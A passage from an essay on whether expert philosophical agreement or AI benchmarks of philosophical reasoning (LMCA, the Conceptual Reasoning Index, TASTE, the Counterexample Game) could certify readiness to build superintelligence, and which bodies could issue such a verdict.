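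One question was about Newcomb's problem, which raises the same issue as the two copies of an AI. An agent can take just a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Causal decision theorists usually take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, while evidential decision theorists take only the closed one. Of the philosophers who gave an opinion in 2020, 39% favored two boxes and 31% favored one. About 40% of all respondents skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough.

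The table gives the results for this question and three others that bear on AI. In the first column of figures, people could choose more than one answer, and the percentages leave out those who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with it. The other two columns cover about 100 leading departments and count only people who chose a single answer, but keep everyone else in the total. Only those two columns can be compared with each other.

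| Answer accepted or leaned toward | All respondents, 2020 | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: two boxes | 39.0% | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| Newcomb's problem: one box | 31.2% | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Ethics: deontology (duties and rights come first) | 32.1% | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Ethics: consequentialism (only outcomes matter) | 30.6% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
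| Ethics: virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 37.0% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 62.1% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1% | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| The mind is physical | 51.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| The mind is not physical | 32.1% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Philosophers were just as divided about consciousness. The most popular theory, with 33% support, was functionalism, which defines a conscious state by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. 39% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% were against it.

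Philosophers' opinions changed little in the eleven years between the two surveys. Moral realism gained 3.5 percentage points in the leading departments, and at that pace it would take most of another century to reach 90%. The largest shift on any question was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every context. Among people who answered both surveys, most shifts were under 2 points. These are net figures, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Still, Bourget and Chalmers think the results fit the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

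The proposed test is agreement among experts, and its result can depend on who counts as an expert. Only 48 survey respondents listed decision theory as a specialty. Of the specialists who took a side on Newcomb's problem, 23% chose one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. If a certifier required three-quarters of specialists to agree, causal decision theory would in effect pass, and the two copies would defect. The existence of God would also pass, since 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept it, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers point out that studying a subject may change people's views, or their views may lead them to study it, and that the survey cannot show whether specialists are right more often.

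A poll of academics also leaves out people who work on the same questions outside academia. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why academic decision theorists disagree so much with those on the forum, many of whom took up the subject because of AI.

### Chalmers's argument about convergence

Perhaps philosophers only need more time. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, gives a reason for doubt. He compares philosophy with the hard sciences, meaning mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and argues as follows:

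1. Philosophers have not converged on answers to their big questions as much as scientists have on theirs.
2. If they have not converged that much on any answers, they have not converged that much on true answers.
3. So philosophers have not converged on the truth about their big questions as much as scientists have.

A question counts as big if people in the field thought it was big at the start of the period. Today's big questions are big partly because people still disagree about them, so a list drawn up now would make any field look stuck.

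For the first premise, Chalmers cites the 2009 survey. Only one of the thirty leading views, that the external world exists and people can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 questions, the leading view had less than 60%. He also compares the 23 open problems that the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. By the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more, but none of Russell's had led to universal agreement. Chalmers admits that a proper test would need surveys from 1809 and 1909, and similar surveys of scientists.

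The second premise could be false, although it looks like a truth of logic. Scientists might have converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers converged weakly on truths. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because what scientists agree on is at least as likely to be true as what philosophers agree on.

His explanation is that philosophical arguments for strong conclusions nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. A mathematician who rejects an axiom, or a physicist who rejects a well-repeated measurement, has to give up far more. In the two-copies case, causal and evidential theorists can each reject the other's starting point. Each side then refines its theory to deal with the other's objections, producing what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement".

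One objection is that philosophy loses credit for its successes, because physics and psychology left it when people found reliable methods for them. Chalmers replies that the comparison can start in 1809 or 1909, after physics had left, and that only a small share of the big questions were later resolved by new fields splitting off. Psychology, for example, has not settled how the mind relates to the body.

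Optimists can also say that agreement on big questions is the wrong test. Timothy Williamson holds that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. Chalmers accepts this, but says that most of the new knowledge concerns smaller questions. Philosophers have rejected some theories, drawn finer distinctions and worked out what follows from what. An engineer could use this progress, but it doesn't settle which decision theory either copy of the AI should follow.

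Philosophers don't fully agree even on which views to reject. Chalmers's main example of a small question that philosophers have settled is whether knowledge is just justified true belief, and the accepted answer is no. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief but does not know the time. Yet 24% of respondents in 2020, and 20% of the specialists who picked one of the listed answers, accepted or leaned toward defining knowledge as justified true belief. Some may have meant it only as a rough definition, but a certifier who required 90% agreement would have to treat even this question as open.

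Chalmers thinks that a person with a good argument may know its conclusion is true even if other experts reject it. But he thinks that a community whose experts seriously disagree does not collectively know the answer. This matters for certification because a certifier has to act for the community. A philosopher who has already found the right decision theory is no help unless the certifier has some reason to believe that philosopher over the others.

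### When agreement is evidence

If philosophers did agree, they could still be wrong. *The P Word*, a reply to Chalmers in Philosophy Now, gives the example of physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. Most philosophers with a view on it accept it, but Chalmers and the article's author both think it is probably wrong. Bourget and Chalmers decline to present their surveys as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends toward the truth.

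A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows when agreement is good evidence. Suppose 101 philosophers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. But if they all took their opinion from one teacher with a 60% chance of being right, the majority also has only a 60% chance, however many philosophers vote. And if each independent voter has only a 40% chance, the majority's chance drops to about 2%. So the voters must be right more often than wrong, and their errors must not have a common source. The voters must also not have been chosen for their answers.

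The Aristotelian Society's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes philosophers' persistent reluctance to settle philosophical beliefs by trusting experts, which favors independent judgment. But philosophers still learn from teachers, who can influence their views. W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on how the world is. The distinction was unpopular for decades afterward, and Chalmers thinks this was partly because of Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students. In a 2009 survey, 65% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the distinction. A certifier who had polled philosophers at the height of Quine's influence might have reported a consensus that later vanished.

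Where philosophers study may also affect their views. In the 2020 survey, those with doctorates from the United States were somewhat more likely to be moral realists, and those with doctorates from continental Europe somewhat less likely. The correlations are weak (0.13 and −0.14), and nationality may explain part of them. About 80% of respondents belonged to the analytic tradition, which is dominant in English-speaking departments, and the survey had no questions from non-Western traditions. Agreement among such similar people would be weaker evidence than the same agreement between traditions with little contact.

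### Whether philosophers judge better than other people

Condorcet's result also requires that philosophers be right more often than not. Nobody can score them on conceptual questions, but psychologists can test whether their answers stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If a philosopher's verdict depends on the order of the questions, something other than the merits of the case is affecting it.

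The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran such tests with variants of the trolley problem. In "Switch", a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In "Push", the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. According to the doctrine of the double effect, they are right, because it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it.

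*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) reports that the order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and also affected which principles they accepted afterward. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, worked in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics did little better, at 62% and 29%.

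The two researchers then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In random order, each person rated Switch and either Push or "Drop", in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

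Across both groups, 45% rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad when Push came first, but 24% did when Switch came first. The order affected philosophers at least as much as other academics. The effect was no smaller with the waiting period, or among philosophers who said they had a stable opinion. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 56% rated Switch and the other case equally in one order and 26% did in the other. That gap was larger than the one for other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

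A second test changed only the wording. In one version, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were stated in terms of deaths, and 32% chose it when equivalent options were stated in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

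However, one of the most striking findings from 2012 did not reappear. Order made no clear difference to how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect (59% and 62%). Trolley cases may also be unusually sensitive to order. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 78% or 89% of philosophers said they would divert the trolley, depending on the order of the questions. But when Bourget and Chalmers checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions, only two order effects passed a threshold that about one would pass by chance.

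There is also some evidence that training helps. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. Framing affected both groups overall, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But in one case, laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving five swimmers or killing a fisherman, while philosophers' answers did not clearly do so. Wiegmann later conceded that the effect on laypeople would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, though he expected a new experiment to replicate it.

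Defenders of philosophical expertise can also say that these experiments measure the wrong thing. In the 2015 study, participants without special instructions typically spent less than a minute on a case, while a philosopher may spend years on a published position and answer many critics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite other research in which philosophers did unusually well on trick math problems, and philosophy graduate students were better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote classic papers on the trolley problem, to change her verdict with the order of the cases. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post added that revising principles to fit judgments about cases is a respectable method. Schwitzgebel replied that this is a problem when those judgments depend on factors the philosophers themselves would reject.

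The defense is a good reason to trust a philosopher's careful work more than the experiments suggest we should. It supports the proposal less, because a certifier who polls philosophers gets quick answers to short questions. The certifier could instead ask for long written judgments and replies to objections, but would then have to decide which were good.

### Agreement through hiring

Suppose a country has 100 philosophers who work on decision theory. 60 accept causal theory and 40 accept evidential theory. Every year 5% of each group retires, and the hiring committees fill every vacancy with a causal theorist because they believe causal theorists reason better. After 30 years, about 91 of the 100 accept causal theory, although nobody has changed their mind or produced a new argument. If the committees had preferred evidential theorists, about 87 would have accepted evidential theory. Since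 the same process can produce agreement on either theory, the agreement isn't evidence about which is right.

No one in this story has tried to pack a panel, and an outsider who looked only at the totals would see a field making progress. Something partly similar happens in real departments. Between the surveys, the share of philosophers in leading departments who believed in a priori knowledge, or knowledge that does not depend on experience, rose from 71% to 75%, but among people who answered both surveys it fell from 74% to 72%. The rise came from changes in who answered, and younger philosophers may explain much of it. This need not reflect unfair hiring, since the newcomers may have heard better arguments, but a certifier would need to know how an agreement came about. Agreement would be much better evidence if many evidential theorists had changed sides after reading a new argument,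 even though this did some harm to their reputations, and if philosophers trained elsewhere had done the same.

### Disagreement among people who reason well

Ten philosophers might make no logical errors, know the same facts and have no careers to protect. After years of discussion, five might still think the copies should cooperate and five that they should defect. Their disagreement would not show that any of them reasons badly. In the 2020 survey, 70% of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

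The ten philosophers might disagree because there is no fact about which theory is right, or because the two sides mean different things by "rational". They might also lack some fact about the world, or fall short of ideal reasoning in a way nobody has noticed. Chalmers believes that ideal reasoners who knew all the fundamental facts about the world could work out every philosophical truth. If he is right, people may still reach agreement by learning more or becoming better reasoners. But the philosophers cannot tell from the disagreement alone which explanation is correct, so they cannot tell whether waiting would help.

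A certifier could still learn from the ten philosophers, who could identify the premise that divides them and list the actions that both sides consider disastrous. Their disagreement would also be a good reason not to declare the question solved, since a group this divided does not collectively know the answer. But if certification required agreement, the certifier could not give a favorable verdict however well the ten had reasoned, and the default rule would determine whether anyone could build superintelligence.

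## How philosophical ability is measured in AI systems

Even if philosophers never agree with one another, AI systems may become better at philosophy than they are. A certifier who adopted the criterion of capable AI would need to know how good the systems were. Developers usually find this out by comparing a system's answers with an answer key. They can check a proof, or run a program to see whether it works. But if an AI concludes that the two copies should cooperate, no answer key shows whether it is right.

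### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld, who work on conceptual questions at the nonprofit Redwood Research, have led an attempt to get around this. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating arguments and leaving the conclusions open. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism. Bob could object that it gives counterintuitive verdicts in trolley cases, or that it breaks down when outcomes have infinite value. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them, that the first challenges something more central to the theory, and that the second is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the second hardly matters if Alice was defending utilitarianism only for finite cases. As evidence that this works in general, Cooper and colleagues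 point out that both sides of a philosophical debate often recognize the same arguments as important, even though philosophers have settled few big debates.

The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset consists of short texts that defend a position, and critiques of those texts. The texts come from books, magazines, blogs, students' coursework and AI models, among other sources. Human raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. "Centrality" is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and "strength" is how far the critique refutes those claims. If their product is 0.25, someone who had fully believed the position should be 75% confident in it after reading the critique. Other scales cover correctness, clarity and irrelevant material, and the rater also gives an overall score.

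The raters' instructions exclude evidence of how many philosophers hold a view. A critique of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, gets a strength of zero if it says only that most philosophers reject dualism. To score higher, it has to give a reason why dualism is false.

### A rated example

One position in the dataset concerns David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", or a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The position offers a counterexample, with names from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

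1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is about what someone believes, premise 2 is that her beliefs are true, and neither appears to be a moral claim.

A critique in the dataset wrongly objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes otherwise, so premise 1 makes no moral claim. Three experts identified the error, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, did not.

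| Scale | Oesterheld | Cooper | Chi Nguyen | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The model's assessment matched the experts' view that the critique was clear and attacked something essential. Its response recognized that premise 1 is grammatically a description, but concluded that the premise contains a hidden moral claim and described the critique as insightful. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Giving the model examples first prevented some of these failures, but not all.

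Another critique attacks premise 2 instead. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The same experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

### How far the raters agree

Agreeing with the ratings would show little if they were only a matter of taste, so four researchers each rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours in total, and were told to change a score only for a good reason, not because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently, and in nearly all cases the final scores were within 0.3 of each other. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true came to agree closely on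 how strong the critique was. This is good evidence that people can judge an argument without first settling the question it is about.

One of the three large disagreements that remained was about a critique of the claim that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, but Cooper gave it 0.35. The raters had different intuitions about the example, and more careful reading would not change them.

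Cooper's intuitions matter more than anyone else's because Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques now in the dataset. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the critiques have only one rating. The raters are also colleagues with similar interests, and Cooper et al. accept that a different group might have disagreed more about intuitions. A panel that included Thomists and Confucians would be a harder test of whether raters agree.

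Raters also cannot always avoid judging conclusions. For example, a position may depend on the claim that people should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique may simply deny that claim. To rate the critique's strength, the rater has to take a side on a question that divides decision theorists.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, the group combined LMCA with two other tests. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes them as follows.

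| Test | Weight in the index | What the model does | What earns points | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates critiques of a position | Agreement with the human ratings | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions | Logical consistency | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory | Correct answers | About 100 |

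According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Human ratings are partly noise, so even an ideal judge would score about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model might put the probability that insects are conscious at 30%, while another copy of it puts the probability that they are conscious and can suffer at 40%. These answers are inconsistent, because two claims cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone. The index uses 567 such tests that the researchers checked by hand. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but passing the tests is a much weaker reason to trust it, because a model that was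 certain that no animal is conscious could pass every test about animals.

DTBench covers situations in which an agent deals with copies of itself, as in the earlier example, or with accurate predictions of its behavior. A model might be told that two copies will choose alike with a probability of 80% and asked what evidential decision theory recommends. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating yields an average of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and defecting yields 5 − 4 × 0.8 = 1.8, so the theory recommends cooperating. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so it has nearly mastered the part of decision theory that has an answer key. DTBench also includes 130 questions about which approach a model favors, but Cooper and colleagues leave these out of the index.

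Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score as of August 10, 2026, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. This score means that the model's ratings still differ noticeably from the experts' and that its opinions are not fully consistent. It is not the percentage of philosophy the model gets right, or its ability as a fraction of an expert's. Fable 5 does better than Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but scored lower here, which suggests that the index does not only measure general ability.

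Progress has been fast. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best model at matching Cooper's ratings. On critiques that Oesterheld had also rated, GPT-5's scores differed from Cooper's by 0.21 on average, while Oesterheld's differed by 0.14. Letting models reason for longer made little difference then, perhaps because developers had trained that skill mainly on mathematics and programming. Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that around August 2027 the best models will begin to score too close to LMCA's ceiling for the test to tell them apart. A certifier would then know that the models judge arguments about as well as the raters, but would need another test to find out whether the models had become better than the raters.

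### Proposing and repairing definitions

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them and changing through the experience. The index covers only evaluation. Cooper and colleagues have also tried having one model write a new critique and a second model rate it after seeing how humans rated other critiques of the same position. They found the second model's ratings fairly accurate and hope to add a test of this kind.

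*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tests models on a task that includes proposing counterexamples and new definitions. One copy of a model looks for a counterexample to a definition, another repairs the definition, and the process repeats. Socrates argues this way in Plato's dialogues, and philosophy students sometimes play it as a game. For example, when the first definition of a game was an activity done for fun, a model proposed a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying it. Five human raters, all trained in philosophy or linguistics, accepted this as a good counterexample because the player is still playing a game.

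Human raters accepted an average of 32% of a sample of 60 counterexamples produced by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 itself accepted 60% of the same sample. In 96 of the 108 cases where a human and the model disagreed, the model had accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. One of these counterexamples described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five human raters said this was not a game, but the model classified it as one and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists.

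The usual statistics could hide this leniency. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the majority of humans was 0.42, while agreement between pairs of humans ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the model judged as well as any of the humans, although it approved almost twice as many counterexamples.

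In a longer experiment, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds on each of 20 concepts. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy, as judged by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that the models were often adding lists of exceptions to definitions that had nothing wrong with them. Better definitions could also have made valid counterexamples rarer, but then accuracy should have kept rising.

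Nobody has had humans play the game under the same rules, and they might also do badly after 50 rounds. Anthropic has since released models stronger than Opus 4.5, and they may play better. Even so, the experiment suggests a risk for any plan in which AIs improve by criticizing one another. If the critic approves bad objections, more rounds can make the result longer without making it better.

### Judging research proposals

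AI safety research also involves many judgments without an answer key, such as which project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

The researchers' agreement rate was only 53% before discussion, but rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only opinions that researchers still held strongly afterward. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement rate of 77%. Fable 5, the best of the models, picked the researchers' choice 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The margin of error was about 10 points, so Fable 5 clearly did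 worse than the humans and may have done little better than guessing. Nearly all the models scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing.

Opus 5, which has the best score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, was among the models that scored near chance. Skill at judging philosophical arguments may not carry over to judging research plans. But the test is small, and models did better when the two proposals answered different questions (Fable 5 reached 69% on those). A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the humans nor the models were given enough resources to form a considered opinion.

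Baig and colleagues raised the agreement rate and made the answer key more reliable by dropping the pairs on which researchers had no strong or clear preference. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would remove the questions a certifier cares most about, such as what the two copies should do, because experts remain divided on them after long discussion.

### A competition for AI philosophers

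The first AI Philosophy Competition evaluates whole essays. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are running it with funding from Forethought, which also published Adelstein's essay. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026. An AI had to write most of each essay, though people could guide it, and entrants had to explain their method. The judges are philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran. First prize is $3,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

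An excellent winning essay would show that AI can produce original philosophy that experts admire, which no rating test can show. But a person may have picked that essay from a hundred drafts before the judges picked it from all the entries. A certifier would also want to know how good the AI's work usually is, and whether the AI can tell its good essays from its bad ones or still depends on human readers to do so.

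### Going beyond human level

All these tests use human judgment as their standard, but superintelligence would by definition be much better at philosophy than the people judging it. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, considers current models worse at philosophy than doctoral students in the field but better than most undergraduates. Both plans he describes, the ladder and Carl Shulman's, are meant to reach a much higher level.

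#### The ladder

On the ladder, each generation of graders, starting with human philosophers, has to recognize philosophy that is better than what it could write itself. Adelstein's example is Derek Parfit, whose work many philosophers can recognize as excellent although they could not have written it. Graders would ignore whether they agreed with a conclusion, unless it was absurd enough to be evidence of bad reasoning. Developers could also train several different AIs as graders and trust the results on which the AIs agreed.

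Small errors could add up over many generations. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards to the next, and that nobody can repair the standards once they go wrong. The chance that they are still sound after ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require each generation to succeed about 99.5% of the time. The real odds could be better if later generations noticed and corrected earlier mistakes, or worse because a grader with slightly wrong standards may score successors that share them more highly.

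Using several graders would help only if they made different mistakes. Adelstein expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training text, and counts this as an advantage because an AI without feelings might otherwise fail to see that pain is bad. But the graders may all pick up the same human errors too, and then their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

Fin Moorhouse, who doubts that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough, discussed the problem with Adelstein on Forethought's podcast. They considered whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since its best work would be beyond their own level. They also discussed the danger that people might select against conclusions that seem weird and so lock in something mediocre. If an AI had submitted an essay calling for the abolition of slavery to a panel of philosophers in Aristotle's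 Athens, they might well have marked it down as absurd, and the first round of evaluation would have removed the AI that was right.

In his essay, Adelstein accepts that graders might at some point lose the ability to recognize work better than their own. But he would find it a bit surprising if this ability abruptly stopped, since it seems to exist in philosophy and in other fields. He also responds to the worry that equally skilled reasoners could keep reaching opposite conclusions. He argues that people already know things that formal skill alone cannot establish, such as that the universe is not five minutes old, and that whatever explains this knowledge may also work for AIs.

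These replies make it plausible that the ladder could reach somewhat above human level, but they are less convincing for a long ladder. The ability to recognize better work could decline a little with each generation, as in the illustration, rather than stop abruptly. Nearly everyone agrees about the age of the universe, so that example doesn't show that graders can recognize the truth when it conflicts with what they believe.

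#### Shulman's plan

Shulman's plan uses success on checkable questions to decide which AIs to trust, so humans don't have to grade philosophy. The AIs would differ in their rules of reasoning, which Adelstein calls "epistemic constitutions". For example, one might trust intuitions about particular cases over intuitions about general principles, and another might do the reverse. Adelstein suggests combining the views of several of the best AIs, so that the quirks of any one constitution do less damage.

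The plan's main advantage is that an AI can't succeed just by impressing philosophers, because its answers are checked against reality. But the winning methods may not work in philosophy, and Adelstein adds that an AI might reason perfectly about ethics and still go wrong because it started from the wrong intuitions. He replies that superintelligent AIs would probably not have ordinary human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. He finds it hard to see what could assure people that an AI had the right answers if even this plan failed. He may be right, but that could equally be a reason to conclude that no such assurance is possible.

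Present models already show a gap between questions where answers can be checked and questions where they can't. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate AI wrote the code. Each problem had a measurable score, so a model could see whether its ideas worked. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, and its choice of experiments was worth 2.3 times as much computing power (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). On TASTE, where no experiment could correct them, models did worse than researchers. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits Cooper and colleagues' claim that training depends on reliable feedback and so tends to leave models weaker where no one can verify the answer.

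A good track record may also fail to distinguish between two constitutions, just as it fails to distinguish between causal and evidential decision theory. An AI that trusts intuitions about cases and one that trusts general principles could do equally well at mathematics and forecasting but disagree about whether to push a man in front of a runaway boxcar.

Timing is an even bigger problem for certification. Adelstein's version of the plan begins with superintelligent AIs, so developers could carry it out only after building the systems the certifier is supposed to rule on. They could try the plan earlier with weaker AIs and learn something about which constitutions work, but they would still have to assume that the best constitution for a weak AI is also the best for a superintelligence.

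### What a high score would certify

If an AI scored 91 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and its developers had not trained it on ratings like those in the test, a certifier could reasonably conclude that it judges philosophical arguments about as well as a few able researchers do, that its opinions are consistent, and that it knows what the main decision theories recommend. People could then use the AI to find mistakes in arguments about whether to build superintelligence, including arguments they liked. A low score would also be informative, because an AI that makes elementary mistakes on the test should not be left to decide what is valuable.

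The score would not show that the AI had the right views, since a causal and an evidential decision theorist could both score close to 91. The AI might also reason less carefully when acting than it did in the test, which is the part of the problem that worries Carlsmith most.

It also could not show that the AI was better at philosophy than the raters. The highly rated critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument treats the premise that all her beliefs are true as a moral claim. But if she had beliefs only about horses, the premise would have no moral consequences, so someone could deny that it is a moral claim. The experts may have a good answer. If they don't, an AI that correctly rated the critique lower because of this flaw would receive a lower score.

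## Which bodies could give the verdict

Even a perfect test of philosophical ability would not declare humanity ready. Some person or body would have to interpret the results, give a verdict and make it count. This certifier would need four things:

- Competence: it can tell whether people have met the criterion for readiness.
- Independence: its members don't gain or lose with the companies or governments that want to build superintelligence.
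- Legitimacy: the people who have to live with the result have reason to accept its authority, even if they disagree with the verdict.
- Power: if it says no, the builders stop.

These requirements can conflict. The people who know most about the most advanced AI tend to work for the companies building it, so a certifier that recruits for competence may lose independence. Voters can give a body legitimacy, but they seldom elect people for their skill in decision theory. The certifier also has to be competent to judge both the state of philosophy and what a particular AI would do with it.

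### Two conditions without a judge

In October 2025, a large group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The ban would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full wording.

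The Statement in effect relies on scientists for competence and on the public for legitimacy, but it doesn't name anyone to decide when either condition holds. Pollsters could measure public buy-in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the organizers' own poll, in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, because someone has to decide which scientists count and how large a majority is "broad". If 85% of machine learning researchers thought superintelligence would be safe but only half of AI safety specialists did, supporters and opponents of building it could both cite the Statement in their favor.

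Philosophers might get a say through the word "safely", since a superintelligence that made a mistaken theory of value permanent would not be safe in any ordinary sense. But AI researchers who are asked about safety will probably think of accidents, weapons and loss of control, which they know how to study. The public might not raise the philosophical problems either, since people could strongly support superintelligence in the hope of medical cures without ever having heard of those problems.

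### A national agency

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for it. The bill is still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says it is unlikely to pass.

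The department could enforce a negative verdict. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need its permission to develop advanced models and again to deploy them. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

However, the department would not give a verdict on superintelligence. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no condition for lifting the permanent ban. A later Congress could still repeal the ban, so the real certifier would be whichever legislators held a majority at the time, and they could use any criterion or none. The temporary pause could be lifted once the department was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, none of which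 requires progress in philosophy.

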